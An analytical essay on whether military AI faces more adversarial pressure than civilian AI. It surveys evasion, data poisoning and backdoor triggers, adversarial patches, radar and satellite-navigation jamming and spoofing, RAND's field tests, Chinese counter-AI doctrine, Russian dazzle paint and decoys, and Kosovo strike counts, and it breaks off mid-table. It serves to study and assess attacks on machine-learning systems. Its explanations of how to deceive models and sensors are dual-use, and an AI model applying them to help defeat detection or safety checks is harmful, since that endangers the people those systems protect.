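# Does military AI face more adversarial pressure than civilian AI?

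## What is claimed about military AI and its opponents?

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces. Some of it finds vehicles in drone footage or steers weapons onto targets, but much of it does routine work such as planning supplies. Most recent military AI uses machine learning. Instead of writing rules by hand, engineers train a model on many examples until it can sort new ones. Civilian AI works the same way. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) say in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the gap between the two is unusually small because armies can easily take over what civilian researchers build.

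Writers on defence often treat military AI as a special case because an enemy hides tanks, sets out decoys, broadcasts false signals and slips bad data into files to make the other side's systems err. *Adversarial pressure* is the effort that opponents put into making a system err, together with how well placed they are to succeed. These writers claim that military AI faces more of it than civilian AI, perhaps so much more that experience with civilian AI is a poor guide. But civilian systems also have opponents, including spammers, card thieves and people who coax chatbots into giving forbidden answers.

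### Who makes the claim

Paul Scharre made an early version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident", a failure in a complex machine whose parts affect one another quickly. Such a failure may be unlikely on any given day, but it will happen with enough use. This applies to both power stations and weapons, but Scharre argues that weapons differ in one respect. Everyone who runs a nuclear plant or a spacecraft wants it to work, whereas a military system has adversaries, and they are "its very reason for being".

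Scharre then lists the further ways a system can fail when it faces an adversary. Information is incomplete, events move faster, and two opposing machines may react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw. The opponent can also deliberately attack the system by hacking its software, sending it false data (spoofing), or learning its habits and exploiting them, which he calls behavioral hacking. Only these deliberate attacks count as adversarial pressure in the strict sense, because the other problems arise in any fast rivalry, even when neither side attacks the other's machines.

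David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar conclusion in IEEE Spectrum by a different argument. A random smear on a stop sign is unlikely to fool an image-recognition model; someone has to work out exactly where to put the tape. Danks writes that in everyday life one might hope nobody will take the trouble, but he thinks that hope is almost certainly unwarranted in defence, where the other side has the "time, energy, and ability". He also argues that armies most want robots where the ground is too dangerous for soldiers. It is dangerous because the enemy holds or contests it, so the enemy also has the most control over what the robot's cameras will see. An opponent's resources and its control over what a system sees don't always go together, since a rich opponent may control very little of it and a poor one nearly all.

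*Sun Tzu Versus AI* (Tangredi, 2021) draws the sharpest contrast between military and commercial AI. Sam Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain, writes that industry has largely designed commercial AI "without deception as an element of its environment", so adapting it for combat will take more time, research and money than its promoters admit. He suggests that readers test this at home by logging in to a shopping site, clicking on sale items that don't interest them, and seeing how easily an algorithm treats false data as true.

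*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) makes a broader scholarly argument, of which deception is only one part. It argues that AI needs plenty of good data and a settled judgement about what counts as a good result. Commerce can provide both because laws, standards and contracts make people's behaviour regular. War usually lacks both, so success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to performance in combat. Once an army relies on AI, its enemies also have an incentive to poison the data and to move the fight to situations the model wasn't trained for. An enemy with no knowledge of machine learning can still undermine a model trained on desert roads by fighting in a forest.

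Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, published the newest restatement in 2026. ARI calls adversarial risk "qualitatively different" and describes the military opponent as "a peer intelligence service" with the means to study a system, find out how it fails and trigger the failure on purpose. However, ARI uses "qualitatively different" to contrast failure under attack with a model's ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs, and banks face both kinds of failure.

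These statements are less independent than their number suggests. JAPCC's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2022 essay from a NATO-linked air power centre, repeats Danks's central passage almost word for word, and ARI cites both that essay and Scharre. The demonstrations overlap as well. Academic researchers, not enemy soldiers, put tape on a stop sign so that a model read it as a speed-limit sign, and made a turtle that a model labelled a rifle. These demonstrations prove that a skilled person can fool a trained model, but they don't show how often enemies do so in war.

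Not everyone who thinks AI weapons are dangerous sees the enemy as the main source of risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues summarise the risks in five categories: failures that nobody notices in the field, decisions that nobody can inspect, lost freedom for researchers, the drift of civilian experts into military work, and arms races. They do not include a category for opponents who deliberately try to fool the weapon.

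### Compared with what?

Scharre's examples are nuclear plants, airliners and spacecraft. They are familiar cases in the study of normal accidents, and they suit his question of how an autonomous weapon might fail as other complex machines do. But nobody is trying to defeat an airliner's autopilot in normal service, so military AI faces more adversarial pressure than these examples almost by definition.

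Comparing military AI with a spam filter instead of an airliner gives a different result. Spam filters and bank fraud detectors exist only because people send spam and commit fraud, so Scharre's phrase about a reason for being applies to them as much as to an air-defence radar. Tangredi's shopping site is a weak example for the same reason. Its software is easy to mislead because few customers gain anything by misleading it, but the fraud detector that checks the payment is also commercial AI, and the bank bought it to detect deception. So the claim may hold for comparisons with safety-critical civilian systems, whose main dangers are wear, weather and human error, but fail for comparisons with civilian security systems.

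The right comparison depends on the question. An official who wants to know whether the methods used to certify an autopilot are adequate for a targeting model should compare those two systems. Spam filters are a better comparison for finding out whether anyone has learned to run a model under constant attack.

Scharre's modern example of machines in a hostile environment is a civilian one, which makes it a partial counterexample to the claim that military AI faces more adversarial pressure. It is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. US regulators first traced the fall to a program that made a large sale within 20 minutes instead of over several hours, and to its interaction with high-speed trading algorithms. In April 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with his own algorithms. The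 causes remain in dispute, and Scharre says only that behavioral hacking may have been one of them. He later distinguishes war from markets on grounds other than the presence of adversaries, chiefly that war has no arbiter who can call a halt.

People on the military side concede that civilian AI faces some of the same pressure. One person interviewed by the trade outlet Breaking Defense cites driverless-car developers, who worry about tape on stop signs. The article adds utilities and financial firms, which increasingly prepare for sophisticated hackers, including nation-states. It still concludes that the armed forces must fund their own research into deceptive data.

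"Military AI" also covers varied systems, and Lindsay doubts that it makes a coherent category. Logistics, personnel, medicine and administration have close civilian counterparts, and rules and procedures insulate them from the turbulence of battle. Tangredi, too, exempts administration and maintenance from his warning. But a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns that an adversary could try to deceive a supply-planning system and lead its users into catastrophic mistakes. Both views can be true, since procedures shield a supply office from the confusion of battle but do not stop an intruder on its network. The claim is strongest for sensing and targeting in combat, and a fair test compares those systems with civilian ones that also have determined opponents.

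### How to fool a trained model

The two sides use the same terms for attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In *evasion*, the attacker alters the input to a trained system to cause a mistake, as with the tape on the stop sign. *Data poisoning* happens earlier and corrupts the data the system learns from. ARI gives the example of a targeting model that consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones because an enemy tampered with its training pictures. The operator sees nothing wrong, because the model is doing what it learned to do. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army trains troops for both kinds of attack, teaching them to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed an opponent junk or poisoned data.

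Attackers also differ in what they know. With *white-box* access, they have the model itself, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. A spammer with a copy of the filter can calculate which words to change. With *black-box* access, the spammer has no copy and must send test messages to their own account to see which arrive. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a study of software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, treats the black-box attacker as more realistic.

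However, "black-box" attackers, who lack access to the model itself, can differ greatly in how much feedback they get. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), from the same field, defines a black-box attacker as someone who can still see the model's outputs, such as its predictions or how confident it is. The spammer can see such outputs, but a soldier who paints a pattern on a truck may never learn whether the drone overhead recognized it as a truck.

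Two kinds of error matter. A *false positive* is a report of a target that is not there. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Scharre recounts that its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike and reported a malfunction. Missing an actual launch would have been a *false negative*. A spam filter makes a false positive when it sends a friend's email to the junk folder, and a false negative when it lets a scam into the inbox.

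No attacker caused the 1983 alarm, but attackers can try to cause either a false positive, for example with a dummy tank, or a false negative, for example with camouflage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that which error is easier to cause depends on the system. Jamming may be enough to drown out a signal, while faking one may require forging a message that passes authentication. But with sensors that detect radar, tremors or emissions, raising a false alarm may be easier than suppressing every trace of something real.

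### Six parts of adversarial pressure

NIST classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. These categories are enough to describe a single attack, but comparing the pressure on two systems over months or years also requires knowing how much the opponents can spend, how often they try, how fast they learn and what they refuse to do.

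| Part | What it covers | What one could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Money, staff, skill and computing power behind the attack | Budgets, specialists, hours of preparation |
| Access | What opponents know of the model, and whether they see its answers | Possession of the parameters, number of queries, or neither |
| Share of the input | How much of what the system sees or learns from is in opponents' hands | Fraction of a scene, a radio band or a training set |
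| Number of attempts | How often opponents try | Attempts per day or per campaign |
| Speed of adaptation | How soon a failed attack returns in a changed form | Hours, weeks or months from defence to counter |
| Limits on the attacker | Laws, costs, fear of reprisal and the attacker's own rules | Penalties, and available attacks that go unused |

The parts interact. An *adaptive adversary*, one who watches how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly, needs some view of the response, so poor access slows adaptation. Many attempts can make up for scant resources, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A crude trick that works once in a thousand tries therefore has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once in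 a thousand tries. An opponent who gets a single try needs a trick that works 63 percent of the time to do as well. That takes preparation, which costs money. (Real attempts are rarely independent, since both sides may learn from each one.)

One possible way to compare pressure on military and civilian AI is by the resources attackers must spend. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a study of decoys inside computer networks, treats the opponent as a population of recurring attackers, including bots, people and AI-assisted agents, and judges a defence by how much it makes them spend. The more an attacker values the target, the more the defence must make them spend to deter them. A card thief may give up after an hour and move on to another bank, while a government that wants to blind a particular radar has fewer substitutes.

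No natural formula combines the six parts into one score. If one system's opponents were ahead on every part, that system would uncontroversially face more pressure. If they had more resources but made fewer attempts, the answer would depend on where the defence is weak, and the same two opponents could rank in opposite orders against systems with different defences.

### Pressure and harm

The strength of an opponent is separate from the seriousness of an error. Scharre defines risk by both the probability of a failure and its consequences, and NIST likewise combines the extent of a threat with the severity of the outcome. Adversarial pressure falls under probability in Scharre's definition and under the extent of the threat in NIST's.

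The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has made lethal errors that no one has shown to involve adversarial pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 2 of their 11 engagements. In one case, the system mistook a Tornado jet for an incoming radar-homing missile. In the other, a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, led to a launch that brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre traces the two accidents to misidentification, a failed friend-or-foe check, interference, poor design and operators who trusted the machine too much or misunderstood it. He does not attribute either accident to Iraqi deception.

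A spam filter is the opposite case because it is attacked constantly, but an attack that gets through is usually just a nuisance. High stakes can attract effort, because an opponent will invest more in causing an error that destroys an aircraft than in one that delivers an advertisement. But adversarial pressure should then be measured by how much opponents invest.

### Kind or degree

Scharre's phrase "one crucial way" and Tangredi's picture of a commercial world without deception both suggest a difference of kind. In a *difference of degree*, both groups have a feature, but one has more of it. In a *difference of kind*, either all of one group has a feature and none of the other does, or one group is past a threshold where the same defences stop working. For example, water at 40 degrees Celsius and water at 60 differ in degree, but a much smaller change, from one degree above freezing to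 one degree below, can ice over a lake and stop a boat from crossing it.

The first form is easy to refute because it takes only one counterexample. The feature cannot simply be having an adversary, since the spam filter has one. A better candidate has to be more specific, such as an opponent who can capture the machine and take it apart, who controls nearly everything it sees, or who holds back a *reserve mode*, a capability or signal setting kept secret in peacetime so that the enemy first meets it in war. To qualify, a candidate must be something that all combat systems face and no civilian system does.

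To test for a threshold, researchers could expose a defence that works against civilian attackers to steadily stronger ones. The difference is one of degree if the defence's error rate rises steadily with the attacker's budget, access or share of the input, and one of kind if the defence holds until it collapses at a level that only military opponents reach. Nobody can calculate that level in advance. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Any threshold would therefore have to be found through trials and experience. Civilian operators have more of that experience because they meet attacks every day, while war, as Lindsay stresses, is rare.

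The clearest sign that adversarial pressure on military and civilian AI differs only in degree would be overlap, with the most heavily attacked civilian systems facing richer, faster or better-placed opponents than some combat systems do. Even so, several differences of degree might together cross a threshold that none of them crosses alone. For example, a defence that blocks a sender after a run of suspicious attempts works against opponents who make many low-effort attempts. It is never triggered by an opponent who prepares for months, rehearses on a captured copy of the system and strikes once, though patience, preparation and stolen copies all exist in civilian crime too.

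## How do opponents deceive military sensors and the AI behind them?

A drone searching for a truck depends on a series of steps, and an opponent can interfere with any of them. Sunlight bounces off the truck, the engine gives off heat and the radio transmits. Some of that energy reaches the drone's sensors, which turn it into pictures or recordings. A model picks out anything that resembles a truck, a navigation receiver supplies the position, and a person or the drone's own software decides whether to strike. Most methods of interference are older than machine learning, so an army that adds AI to its sensors faces opponents who already know how to deceive them.

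### From the truck to the operator

Camouflage changes the energy that leaves an object. Paint and nets alter its colour and outline, and insulation hides engine heat. A *decoy*, a false target meant to pass for a real one, has to reproduce the signals that camouflage hides. An inflatable tank may look real to a camera, but it is cold and reflects radar poorly, so a convincing one also needs a heater and some metal. Singer and Graham list one Chinese firm selling camouflage that works against cameras, heat sensors and radar together, and another selling full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. China also supplies Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models to attract Ukrainian drones, according to Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) in the German newspaper taz.

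Radar sends out pulses and records their echoes, so an opponent can deceive it by altering the echo. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates that meet at right angles, bounces a pulse straight back to its source. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, says that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section, the standard measure of echo strength, of 500 square metres, which is enough to obscure objects next to it. A Luneburg lens works similarly, using a ball that focuses the incoming wave onto a reflecting surface at the back. Russia fits these lenses to cheap unarmed drones made of foam or wood. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) says that their echo is close enough to that of an armed Shahed attack drone for defenders to treat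 them as threats.

*Jamming* drowns out a signal, and it works better against a radar when the target is farther away. The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The signal from a jammer on the target makes only the return trip, so it weakens with the square. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength but the jamming only to a quarter. An opponent can also spoof a radar with a digital radio frequency memory, a device that records the radar's pulse and plays it back late. Each microsecond of delay makes the false object appear about 150 metres farther away.

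Satellite navigation can be jammed or spoofed. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. A spoofer instead broadcasts imitations with slightly wrong timing, and an error of one microsecond in a signal changes the apparent distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate than the open ones that airliners and ships use. A spoofed drone may recognise a truck correctly but report it in the wrong field, and training its recognition model better would not prevent that error.

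Jamming also helps explain why some drones carry AI models. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, describes the sequence in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a reprint of a France 24 article from June 2026. Armies responded to the spread of drones by jamming their radio links. Developers then built drones that could finish an attack without a link. These drones need software that recognises targets by itself, which gives opponents something new to deceive.

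An intruder who poisons a model's training pictures can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a vehicle's roof. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor because their pictures lack the trigger. Poisoning the pictures normally requires access to the developer's files. In war, however, an army may retrain its models on footage from the front, where the enemy has partly arranged the scenes. If analysts label a dummy gun as a real one, the next version of the model will learn their mistake without any break-in.

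Opponents can also deceive a human operator with no AI involved. Maurin, who served in the war in Ukraine and later founded a company that makes decoys, describes how his command post near Pokrovsk did this in January 2025. The post did not know which side held a trench that its men were due to occupy. Maurin knew that the Russians were listening, so he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the trench. Opponents can also overload operators who do work with AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough false positives would occupy the people who review a model's detections until they had to ignore the model.

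### China's counter-AI doctrine

The Chinese military has combined these methods into a plan for attacking AI itself. Singer and Graham describe its "counter-AI warfare" as a campaign against data, algorithms and computing power. PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, argued in May 2025 that the most reliable approach was to attack all three at once.

Attacks on data include most of the methods described in the previous paragraphs, as well as emitters that imitate another vehicle, down to the vibration of its engine. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points or cause fruitless searches. Chinese analysts also recommend manoeuvring in unexpected ways, so that events no longer fit the patterns on which the enemy trained its systems. Attacks on computing power include missile strikes and hacking aimed at data centres, and electromagnetic clutter that keeps the enemy's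 limited processors busy. Unlike ordinary deception, this clutter can work even if the enemy recognises the signals as false, because rejecting them takes time.

In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the attacking Blue force fired at night on what seemed to be Red's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move away to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. Red's commander explained afterwards that he had spread decoy guns over the range, together with "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had selected the decoys, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them.

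The exercise is good evidence that the Chinese military practises against AI-assisted targeting, but weaker evidence that the AI was at fault. The explanation comes from the winning commander, umpires decided the losses, and Singer and Graham's account does not separate the errors of Blue's software from those of its officers. Dummy guns have long fooled human gunners too. The exercise also demonstrated only the attack on data.

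The doctrine shows how much organised effort a military opponent may bring. Chinese forces train drone pilots to tell real targets from fake ones, and Chinese researchers study how underwater drones can ignore acoustic decoys, so they are preparing to resist deception as well as practise it. But some of the software that Singer and Graham count as part of this effort has an obvious civilian use. Tencent Cloud sells tools that stop malicious instructions and tainted data from reaching large language models, and RealAI sells a program that automatically generates inputs to fool a model and tests how well the model resists them. A bank can use this kind of program to test its own model, and an army can use it to attack someone else's.

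### RAND's Jeep, reflectors and voices

An *adversarial patch* is a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image-recognition model fail. Unlike an inflatable tank, its only purpose is to exploit machine learning. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such attacks would work outside a laboratory. They imagined a US force using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to find one valuable enemy asset. The enemy could not hack into the US network, so it had to change something in the physical world.

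For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler through dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed patches to the Jeep in some runs and laid them on the ground along its route in others. They then ran three detection models on the footage. They had designed the patches with white-box access to these models, which is the best case for an attacker.

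When the researchers digitally added the patches to the pictures used to train the models, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. The printed patches were far less effective. At about 100 feet, they made it harder for the models to locate the Jeep, which was detected as two separate objects in one example. Above roughly 100 feet, they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding from distant surveillance aircraft might require patches the size of football fields, which would be too large for moving vehicles.

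However, the models were poorly suited to the scene, since none had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. They still located it in most of the frames without patches, so the comparison is informative, but it is weak evidence about a detector that an army has trained for the job. The height limit also matters less for an attack drone than for a surveillance aircraft, because a drone that dives at a truck has to pass through the last 100 feet, where a patch might still disrupt its detector.

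Zhang and colleagues added a calculation about video. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 99 percent of frames. The model then detects the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, and at 30 frames a second,

100 frames ÷ 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds.

They argue that one correct detection every 3.3 seconds would be enough for a clever program to track the vehicle. If each frame is an independent trial with a 1 percent chance of detection, the vehicle has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames.

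A note in the report states the assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. In real video they are correlated, because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. Suppose the patch fails only from one angle, and the drone sees it from that angle for one second in every hundred. The patch still succeeds in 99 percent of frames, but the tracker gets 30 detections in one second and then none for 99 seconds, by which time the truck may be gone. The calculation also leaves out false positives. A program that reacts to one positive frame in a hundred will also react to any rock that the model mistakes for a truck in one frame in a hundred.

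The radar test used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image and works at night. The researchers trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, and scored it by mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a model locates and identifies objects. The model's score fell from 57 to 32 when the researchers added the reflection of a one-foot corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with the centred reflectors, it scored 56.

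The researchers simulated these reflectors by calculating what the reflection would look like and adding it to existing images, so the test shows how the model responds to a bright spot, not how well soldiers could produce one in the field. A later paper on the same problem, *SAIPAS* (2025), also simulates its attack, and notes that no validated flight test of such an attack from start to finish had yet been published.

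The third test used a model that identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese from short clips and was right 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds nearly inaudible static computed from a model's parameters, reduced accuracy to 70 percent. The researchers had built the attack against a different kind of speech model, which made it less effective here. Ordinary static reduced accuracy to 56 percent. The simplest manipulation, lowering the recording's sampling rate, did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 32 percent. When the researchers sent clips over an actual radio, even the unaltered ones arrived too noisy for automatic transcription.

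RAND concluded overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective methods that don't depend on AI. Because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference, the researchers tested only attacks that cause false negatives and left decoys for later work. Their results are therefore not evidence against the use of decoys, which Red reportedly used at Zhurihe.

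### Printed patterns since 2022

In more recent experiments, patches had some effect from above the 100 feet (30 metres) at which RAND's had stopped working, but digital tests did not predict which design would work best outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, photographed cars from about 40 and 60 metres and compared a poster-sized patch on the roof with long strips laid around the car. In digital tests the strips did best, reducing the model's confidence that an object was present by about 86 percent. Outdoors the roof patch did better because it stayed consistently visible. Woo and Lee also gave the attacker white-box access to the model, a version of the 2018 detector YOLOv3.

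Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attribute much of the difficulty of deceiving aerial perception with decals to printing and resolution. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and the flat area of a truck's roof limits the decal's size. In their set-up, each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide spans only about 36 pixels and its fine detail blurs. They designed their decals within these limits from the start.

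They also compared every attack with a control patch of the same size and found that much of the apparent success against object detectors came simply from having something on the vehicle. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the control's success rate on any of the four detectors. A soldier who throws a sheet over a truck may therefore get much of the benefit without knowing anything about the model. When the researchers printed their decals and photographed them, they detected no effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the printed decals could be useless or could work about as well as expected.

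Some reports of "real-world" success need similar care. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) ran its physical tests on 1:24 scale model cars. Such tests can show that a pattern survives printing and photography, but they can't reproduce haze, mud or the distance at which a road first comes into a drone's view.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme to test battlefield AI. The programme's page, *SABER*, says that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks therefore "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories where they controlled the data and had access to the model. Their results may therefore overstate what an enemy could do, but they may also understate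 it, because an enemy could combine several attacks.

SABER is to run for 24 months and build a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. The first phase of exercises has four events over nine months, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's public descriptions cover aims and methods but give no attack success rates.

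### Striped trucks and mannequins

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two patterns, one of zebra-like stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. In both, the paint covered most of the vehicle, including its wheels and tyres.

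The photographs show that the paint exists, but its purpose is a reasonable inference. Pro-Russian bloggers said it was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, and one named the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last part of its flight. Newdick thinks the paint is more likely to help earlier, while a drone is still searching for targets by itself. Stripes that stop a drone from recognising a truck might not make it lose track of one it has already found, and a high-contrast pattern could even be easier to follow.

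The paint is thought to work by making trucks look unlike the images on which engineers trained the model. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, gives this explanation in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). In the lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), he says that models often rely on a few specific features and can fail when those features are missing. The stripes only have to be unfamiliar, and nobody had to compute them from the model's parameters, so they aren't adversarial patches in the strict sense. Humphreys expects any one design to stop working once engineers have retrained the model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. But Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warns that a model trained too aggressively on stripes might flag a logo on a civilian van.

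No one has published figures on how many striped and plain trucks drones have found or missed, and opinions differ. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms. A Ukrainian officer told United24 Media that it would not prevent strikes at all, but he would have reason to say so whether or not it worked. Paint does little to hide a hot engine, so the stripes may have little effect on a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera.

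An earlier Russian trick has somewhat better support. In August 2023 satellite images showed bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Moore's statement is evidence that tyres can confuse a model, but not that they saved a bomber. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground to misdirect strikes. Those outlines could mislead a person looking at a satellite photograph as easily as a model.

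It is less clear that the mannequins were meant to fool AI. In November 2026 a Telegram channel published footage of dummies in military clothing at improvised positions along roads in occupied Ukraine, imitating the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that the channel's analysts thought the dummies were "likely" meant to counter drones that find and attack targets automatically. But it also reports that Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking the real teams since at least May, so the Russians would have had good reason to put out dummies even if every Ukrainian drone had a human pilot.

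Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes a case from December in which Ukrainian drone operators came across dummy launchers that the Russians had left in plain view near much better hidden real ones. This placement exploits a searcher's tendency to stop looking after finding something, which people have too.

### Would the same trick fool a person?

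One way to tell attacks on machine learning from older kinds of deception is to give a person the same picture or recording. A good inflatable launcher may deceive both the person and the model, but anyone would recognise a zebra-striped truck on an otherwise empty road as a truck. The difference is even clearer in RAND's voice test, where a 10 percent cut in the sampling rate significantly reduced the model's accuracy but was inaudible to a human listener.

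Zhang and colleagues argue that an enemy has little reason to use a trick that works only on machines. If a transmitter can insert false objects into a radar image that deceive both the analyst and the software, they see little point in inserting a subtle pattern that deceives only the software. On this view, AI adds little to the adversarial pressure that radar already faced. Maurin, by contrast, wants armies to aim their decoys at the enemy's automated systems, but he concedes that he has not observed the effect he proposes.

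The argument is weaker when no person looks at the image. In RAND's own scenario, people can examine only a small share of the incoming data, so they review the model's detections and never see most of what it misses. A reviewer may notice that a detected gun is a dummy, but will probably not see a truck the model missed, however strange it would look to a person. As armies use software for more of the search, tricks that fool only software become more useful.

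These patterns may also attract the attention of any human who does look, because they have to be strange enough to confuse a model. Newdick notes that engineers could train drones to hunt for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Researchers are trying to avoid this problem. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns designed to deceive both human observers and detectors, and reports lower detection rates on several models. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds its patterns from shapes and colours closer to those of ordinary military camouflage, but does not claim that they would hide anyone in the field.

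AI also makes errors more uniform. Human pilots differ in eyesight, experience and suspicion, so a disguise that deceives one may not deceive another. Drones that carry copies of the same model have the same blind spots, so a pattern that works against one should work against all of them in similar conditions until someone updates the software. This gives an enemy more reason to look for such a pattern. Civilian AI has the same weakness. A spammer who finds a wording that gets past one copy of a filter can use it against every account the filter protects.

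## How well have decoys worked, from Kosovo to Ukraine?

An army can try to measure how many enemy weapons its decoys drew, what share of the enemy's strikes they wasted, and what the exchange cost each side. Maurin judges decoys partly by whether the enemy spends more on attacking a decoy than the deceiver spent on making it. He also asks whether the deception gave the deceiver freedom to act elsewhere, a benefit that may matter more but is much harder to measure.

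All three counts depend on someone finding out afterwards what a weapon hit. Attackers who are completely fooled by a decoy will record a destroyed launcher, so their own figures leave out the most convincing decoys. The other side knows which launchers were wooden, but outsiders can seldom check its claims. Banks can measure fraud more easily, because customers usually complain when a thief empties their account.

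Both sides also have reasons to misreport. Attackers want to report that they destroyed real weapons, and an army under attack wants to seem unhurt. An army that uses decoys can gain from boasting about them, even falsely, because an enemy who expects dummies may hesitate over real targets. It can also gain from silence, since publicity may prompt the enemy to look more closely. Ukraine's General Staff declined to discuss dummy weapons for *Destroy me quickly*, a 2024 Ukrainska Pravda article about them, saying the subject was too sensitive.

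### Kosovo's missing tanks

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the Serbian province of Kosovo. Many of the strikes targeted army units in Kosovo, which dispersed, hid their vehicles in woods and villages, and set out dummies. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) describes fake tanks made of milk-carton material, and wood stoves with their chimneys tilted to look like guns. Some dummies held water, which warmed in the sun and imitated a vehicle's heat.

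Estimates of what the strikes had hit differed enormously.

| Source of the count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serb military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO's review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

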